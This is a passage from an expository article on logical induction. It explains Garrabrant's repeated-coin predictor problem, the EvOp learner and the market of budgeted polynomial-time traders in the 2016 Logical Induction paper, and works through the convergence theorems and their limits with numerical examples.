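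H still bets on the rest of each block, so a predictor that also outputs 1/2 at the second position defeats H. A third predictor can correct the third position, and so on. The constant 1/2 predictor corrects every position, but it doesn't defeat G, because G's record wins repeatedly return G to the lead.

The definition therefore depends on having the corrected predictors available for comparison. For example, in EvOp's failure with two imperfect predictors, predictor A bets only at the first position of each block, and B bets only on the rest. If these were the only two predictors, both would be undefeated, because B's bets keep reversing the lead. Once every fast program is available, the constant 1/2 predictor defeats A, and a copy of B that outputs 1/2 at the second position defeats B.

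### The stricter version and later work

Garrabrant also described a version he could solve, which replaces the limit of the product with its lower limit (lim inf). Q then defeats P if its lead passes every fixed size, even if the lead keeps collapsing afterwards. A predictor is undefeated in this stricter sense if each rival's lead over it stays bounded. Garrabrant wrote that he had an algorithm for finding one, provided the predictor is undefeated even by rivals that run in exponential time. He had not posted the algorithm.

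The constant 1/2 predictor meets the stricter condition on ordinary pseudorandom bits, where each rival's gain has an upper limit. No predictor meets it on the repeated coin. In each block where G bets, any predictor P outputs either less than 1/2 on at least half the positions, or 1/2 or more on at least half. At least one of these cases must occur in infinitely many blocks. A rival can copy P except at positions of that kind, where it outputs 2/3 if P is below 1/2, or 1/3 if P is 1/2 or above. The coin favours the rival in infinitely many of those blocks, and each block is so much longer than the earlier ones that the rival's gain exceeds all its past losses. This is why Garrabrant's solution to the stricter version doesn't solve his original problem.

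For the original version, Garrabrant would also have accepted an algorithm that works only when there is a polynomial-time predictor that no exponential-time rival defeats. This is easier because the algorithm has to succeed on fewer sequences, but it is still impossible to determine from any finite number of bits whether a rival's lead will keep growing or collapse, as G's does.

*History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant's account of this period, mentions no answer to the question. He recalls that in January 2016 he found a way to pass a stronger version of the Benford test, using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose, and that they began writing a paper about it. This was apparently the EvOp paper, in which Garrabrant and colleagues proved nothing about finding undefeated predictors that are not Bayes-optimal.

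## Logical induction on delayed coin flips

EvOp ignores most of a gambler's predictions, so the gambler gets credit for each hidden coin at most once. Five months after MIRI announced EvOp, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a learner that limits gamblers differently. It replaces the weighted predictors with a market, in which programs called traders bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as the learner's probabilities. A trader that bets on the same coin thousands of times before anyone has computed the result must be able to cover thousands of losses, so a lucky guess can't bring it lasting influence.

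### Prices, traders and exploitation

For each sentence of a formal language, such as "bit 729 of the sequence is a 1", the market has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of $0.40 on day n means the learner gives the sentence a probability of 0.4 on that day. Proofs come from a *deductive process*, a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n it might list all theorems with proofs of at most n characters.

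A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices, so the trader doesn't have to compute the prices, which it usually couldn't do in the time allowed. A trader can abstain from disputing a price by not trading, so it doesn't need the special rule for abstaining that predictors needed in subsequence induction.

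A bet's value is unknown until a proof arrives, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider every value it could still have. A *plausible* value of a trader's holdings is their value under some way of labelling every sentence "true" or "false" that agrees with the published list and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

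Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the plausible value of the trader's holdings never falls below −$9.50, which it reaches on day 19. On day 20 the trader's shares are worth $10 more than it paid for them, and its profit grows by $0.50 a day from then on. The trader exploits this market, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at $0.50.

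The lower limit is essential. A trader might buy 10 shares and resell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It makes money every time, but its possible losses grow without bound, so it doesn't exploit the market.

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes the logical induction criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money for whoever accepts it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that probabilities should obey the usual rules because breaking them exposes a person to such bets. Avoiding every Dutch book would require certainty about every theorem, since a bookie who has proved a theorem can profit from anyone who still doubts it. A logical inductor only has to withstand bookies that run in polynomial time and take limited risks.

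The market also prevents inconsistencies that EvOp allowed, such as a probability of 0.7 for both a sentence and its negation. At those prices, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.40 and must pay out exactly $1. It gains $0.40 a day without risk, so the prices can't last.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. On day n, their algorithm does the following.

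1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy with a budget of b dollars. The copy makes the same trades as the original, but scales them down if they could lose more than the budget. If the original's plausible value fell to −b or lower on any earlier day, the copy stops trading for good.
3. It adds up the trades of all the copies. The k-th trader's copy with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b) in this sum.
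4. It searches for prices at which the combined trades can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Such prices always exist because every strategy must depend continuously on the prices. If the combined trader buys a share at $0.49 and sells it at $0.51, it does neither at some price in between. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham explains that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to all the prices at once. Without continuity, a trader could take a sentence stating that its own price is below $0.50, buy it at any price below $0.50, and sell it at any other price. The trader would then trade at every price.

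The combined trades can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... dollars, so their total gain stays below $1. The copies' budgets, multiplied by their weights, add up to $2, which is the most that they can lose between them. A copy of the k-th trader with budget b can therefore never gain as much as

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

For the copy of the tenth trader with a budget of $5, the limit on gains is $98,304. If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to make all its trades, and that copy's gains would exceed its limit. Like the mixture bound, the limit depends on the copy's starting weight, but it holds however late the results arrive.

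### Fifty-five bets on one coin

In Garrabrant's sequence of repeated coins, a single pseudorandom bit fills positions 729 to 783, the first block on which the gambler G bets. Suppose G is now a trader and the price of "this bit is a 1" is $0.50 at each of these positions. G buys one share a day and pays $27.50 for 55 shares. Because the shares all depend on the same bit, G will eventually gain or lose $27.50. Until the result arrives, the worst plausible value of its holdings is −$27.50.

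A copy of G with a budget of $1 buys two shares and then stops for good. A copy with a budget of $28 can buy all 55 shares, which leaves it $0.50 to risk. G's next block has about 15 trillion positions and starts long before the first result is available, so the copy buys one share there and stops.

Only copies with budgets of at least about $7.6 trillion can make every bet in the second block. Such a copy has a weight below 2^(−7.6 trillion), so its trades barely affect prices even if it wins.

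In a mixture of predictors, by contrast, G can reinvest winnings it hasn't received yet. At even odds, predicting 2/3 is equivalent to betting a third of one's money on a 1, which multiplies the money by 4/3 after a win and by 2/3 after a loss. The mixture applies the win or loss factor at each of the 55 positions, as if G had collected its winnings from position 729 before betting at position 730. A trader that can't lose more than a third of its money on the block gets the factor only once.

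| | If the bit is 1 | If the bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| G's weight in a mixture, relative to constant 1/2 | multiplied by 7.4 million | divided by 4.8 billion |
| Money of a trader that bets a third of it on the block | multiplied by 4/3 | multiplied by 2/3 |

With fair coins, the trader in the second row gradually loses nearly all its money. After 50 wins and 50 losses, it has about 0.3 per cent of what it started with.

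### Learning the frequency of unpredictable bits

Budgets prevent G from moving the price away from 1/2. Two theorems show that, for suitable sequences, the price also moves to 1/2 if it starts elsewhere.

Both theorems define unpredictable bits by their frequencies. A *weighting* gives each day n a number w(n) between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to infinity. It selects an infinite part of the sequence, and can count some days only partly. The theorems consider every weighting that a trader could produce, which means that a polynomial-time program can write w(n) as a continuous formula in the prices up to day n. Let x(n) be 1 if sentence n is provable and 0 if it is disprovable. The weighted frequency of true sentences after n days is

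(w(1)x(1) + ... + w(n)x(n)) / (w(1) + ... + w(n)).

The simpler theorem concerns sentences that a polynomial-time program can list, each of which is provable or disprovable. If the weighted frequency of provable sentences converges to p for every weighting a trader could produce, then the price of sentence n on day n converges to p.

This doesn't cover repeated coins. On the weighting that selects only G's blocks, for example, the frequency of 1s swings back and forth forever.

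The stronger theorem allows for late results by considering fewer weightings. A *deferral function* d assigns to each day n a later day d(n), and some program must be able to compute d(n) in time polynomial in d(n). A weighting is *d-patient* if there is a constant C such that, for every n,

w(n) + w(n+1) + ... + w(d(n)) ≤ C.

If the result for day n arrives by day d(n), a patient weighting can put only a limited total weight on the days from n to d(n).

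The target can now be a sequence of rational probabilities p(1), p(2), ..., which may depend on prices in the same way the weights do. Suppose there is a deferral function d such that the weighted average of p(i) − x(i) goes to zero for every d-patient weighting that a trader could produce. Then the difference between p(n) and the price of sentence n on day n goes to zero.

The proof constructs a trader that would exploit any other prices. Suppose p is always 1/2, but the price is below $0.40 on infinitely many days. The trader buys when the price is low and never has more than one share open in total. To keep its strategy continuous, it buys nothing at $0.45 or above, as much as this limit allows at $0.40 or below, and a proportionate amount in between. It counts a share bought on day i as open until it has confirmed the result and day d(i) has passed.

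These purchases form a d-patient weighting, so in the long run half the shares pay $1. The trader never pays more than $0.45 for a share, so it gains at least $0.05 per share on average. Its profits grow without limit while its open bets never put more than $0.45 at risk, so it exploits the market. If prices are too high instead, a trader that sells shares exploits the market in the same way.

The theorem also has a one-sided form, which is useful when no available prediction is exactly right. If the weighted frequency of 1s under every patient weighting eventually stays above each number below 0.4, the price eventually does too. The same holds for upper limits.

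### Whether the theorem covers the repeated coin

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the theorem for patient weightings to a sequence similar to the repeated coin. Each block is ten times as long as the one before, and the parity of a single digit of π determines whether every sentence in it is true. The positions of these digits are values of the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function defined with a fixed number of up-arrows. If the parities are as hard to predict as they appear, the market's prices converge to 1/2.

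Extending this result to Garrabrant's original sequence is an inference. Suppose first that the coins are truly random. A patient weighting gives each block a total weight of at most C, however long the block is. If it gives each of 100 blocks a weight of 1, the share of 1s typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.05, and this difference shrinks as more coins arrive. With probability 1, the theorem's condition holds for all patient weightings at once, because there are only countably many.

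For computed bits, the theorem needs the extra assumption that the bits can't be inferred from the market's prices, because the weightings can depend on those prices. The market is much slower than its traders, and by day k its algorithm may have to check 2^k combinations of true and false sentences. That gives it enough time to compute Garrabrant's bit f(k), which takes 2^k steps. The assumption is far more plausible if f also takes too long for the market to compute, as the digits of π chosen by Garrabrant and colleagues are meant to.

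We can again infer that the theorem also covers a version of the entangled Benford test. The target log10(2) is irrational, so p(n) can be its first n binary digits, as in subsequence induction. If the first digits of the enormous numbers are unpredictable in the required sense, the price of question n on day n converges to log10(2).

The original test, however, requires an answer to question n by time 2^n, when the algorithm may have reached only some earlier day m. An answer from day m is acceptable if n is at most a polynomial in m, because the traders can then still write down question n on day m. The algorithm would meet the deadline if it finished day m within time 2^(p(m)) for some polynomial p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove no such limit, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the algorithm passes the test as stated.

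Unlike the Benford learner, a logical inductor provably converges on each sentence, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a higher one. The limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution, even over sentences that nobody can prove or disprove.

### Prices that look biased

A market that prices every repeated coin correctly can still seem badly biased. Suppose the blocks have lengths 1, 10, 100 and so on, the coins come up 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the price is always $0.50.

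| Position | Share of 1s so far | Average price minus share of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.091 | 0.409 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 111 | 0.910 | −0.410 |
| 202 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1,111 | 0.091 | 0.409 |
| 2,020 | 0.500 | 0 |

The average error never converges, but it keeps returning to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for every sequence of decidable sentences that a polynomial-time program can list. For any weighting that a trader could produce, the weighted average of price minus result comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, its limit is zero. Traders could reliably profit from a bias that stayed on one side of zero by a fixed amount, but perhaps not from one that changes sign unpredictably.

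The average error is guaranteed to converge to zero if the weighting leaves enough time between bets. This holds when all the weight falls on days d(1), d(2), d(3), ..., for some increasing deferral function d, and a program can compute the result for day d(n) in time proportional to d(n+1). For example, if computing bit n takes 2^n steps, the days 10, 1,024 and 2^1024 are far enough apart. EvOp's independent subsequences are spaced similarly.

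In the proof of this result, a trader bets a small fraction of its wealth each time and closes each bet before making the next. Here it can reinvest its winnings because it has already received them, so its wealth grows multiplicatively, like the weight of a predictor in a mixture.

Conditional probabilities can show whether the market has learned how bits are related. If position 730 repeats the bit at position 729, for example, a good learner should be certain of the second bit once it has assumed the first. Garrabrant and colleagues decided against judging the market this way because they wanted reliable probabilities for single sentences. The first n − 1 sentences have 2^(n−1) possible combinations of results, and small errors in the probabilities conditional on each combination could add up to a useless estimate for sentence n.

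### Small errors and unsettled debts

The frequency theorems rule out errors of a fixed size that recur forever. A trader that profits from such errors can wait arbitrarily long between bets. If the errors shrink over time, the trader may lose most of its profit by waiting.

This complicated later attempts to prove that an agent using a logical inductor would keep *exploring*, or trying actions at random to learn their effects. Suppose the agent should explore on day n with probability 1/n, and the market prices a share in "the agent explores on day n" at 1/n dollars, but the agent never explores. A trader that sells one such share every day collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... dollars, which grows without limit. If each result arrives before the next sale, the trader never risks more than $1 and exploits the market.

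If the results arrive late, the trader's possible debts grow. After 1,000 sales with no results, it has collected about $7.49 but might owe $1,000. It could limit its debts by waiting for each result before selling again. But if the result for day n arrives on day 2n, it can sell only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and collects less than $2 altogether. Neither strategy exploits the market, so the criterion gives no contradiction. The obvious proof that the agent keeps exploring therefore fails, but this doesn't show that the agent might really stop.

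The proof works again if there are infinitely many days, each settled before the next, on which the prices still add up to infinity. A constant delay of 10 days is short enough, because 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/30 + ... is infinite. A doubling delay also works if the exploration probability falls more slowly, as 1/log2(n), because the trader can then collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... dollars on days 2, 4, 8 and so on.

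Kramár's two predictors that approach each other present a similar problem. The gaps between them add up to infinity over all positions, but to a finite number over positions spaced far enough apart for each result to arrive before the next bet. His counterexample applies to every learner whose feedback arrives that late, so even a logical inductor can fall further and further behind one of the two predictors in total log loss. This is compatible with the logical induction criterion, which limits what traders can earn with bets they can afford but doesn't require the market to match every predictor's score.

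### Running time and convergence

The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, checking possible sets of prices against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences in that day's trades. A hundred unrelated sentences have about 10^30 such assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

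The same construction works with linear-time traders, which would make the market faster but less capable. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested testing a small collection of fast traders in a limited domain, using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. They left open whether such a system would learn logical patterns well in practice.

The theorems also give no useful rate of convergence. The limit on a trader's gains shows how long a wrong price could last. Suppose the price of the repeated coin stays at $0.40, and the trader that buys low is tenth on the list with a budget of $5. It gains $0.10 per share on average, so it may need to settle about 983,000 shares before its gains reach the limit of $98,304. With the delays in the EvOp example, where the result for position n arrives at position 2^(n/2), the trader may have to wait for results hundreds of thousands of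 times, each wait exponentially longer than the last. Other traders could correct the price sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that the waiting time for provable sentences in general has no computable upper bound. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any ε > 0, a day after which the price must stay above 1 − ε if the sentence is provable. Another program could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a value of ε with a day, later than the calculated one, on which the price was 1 − ε or less. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a number below 1. But no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe all computations.

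The criterion also does not restrict the prices on any particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on only finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23, produces another logical inductor.
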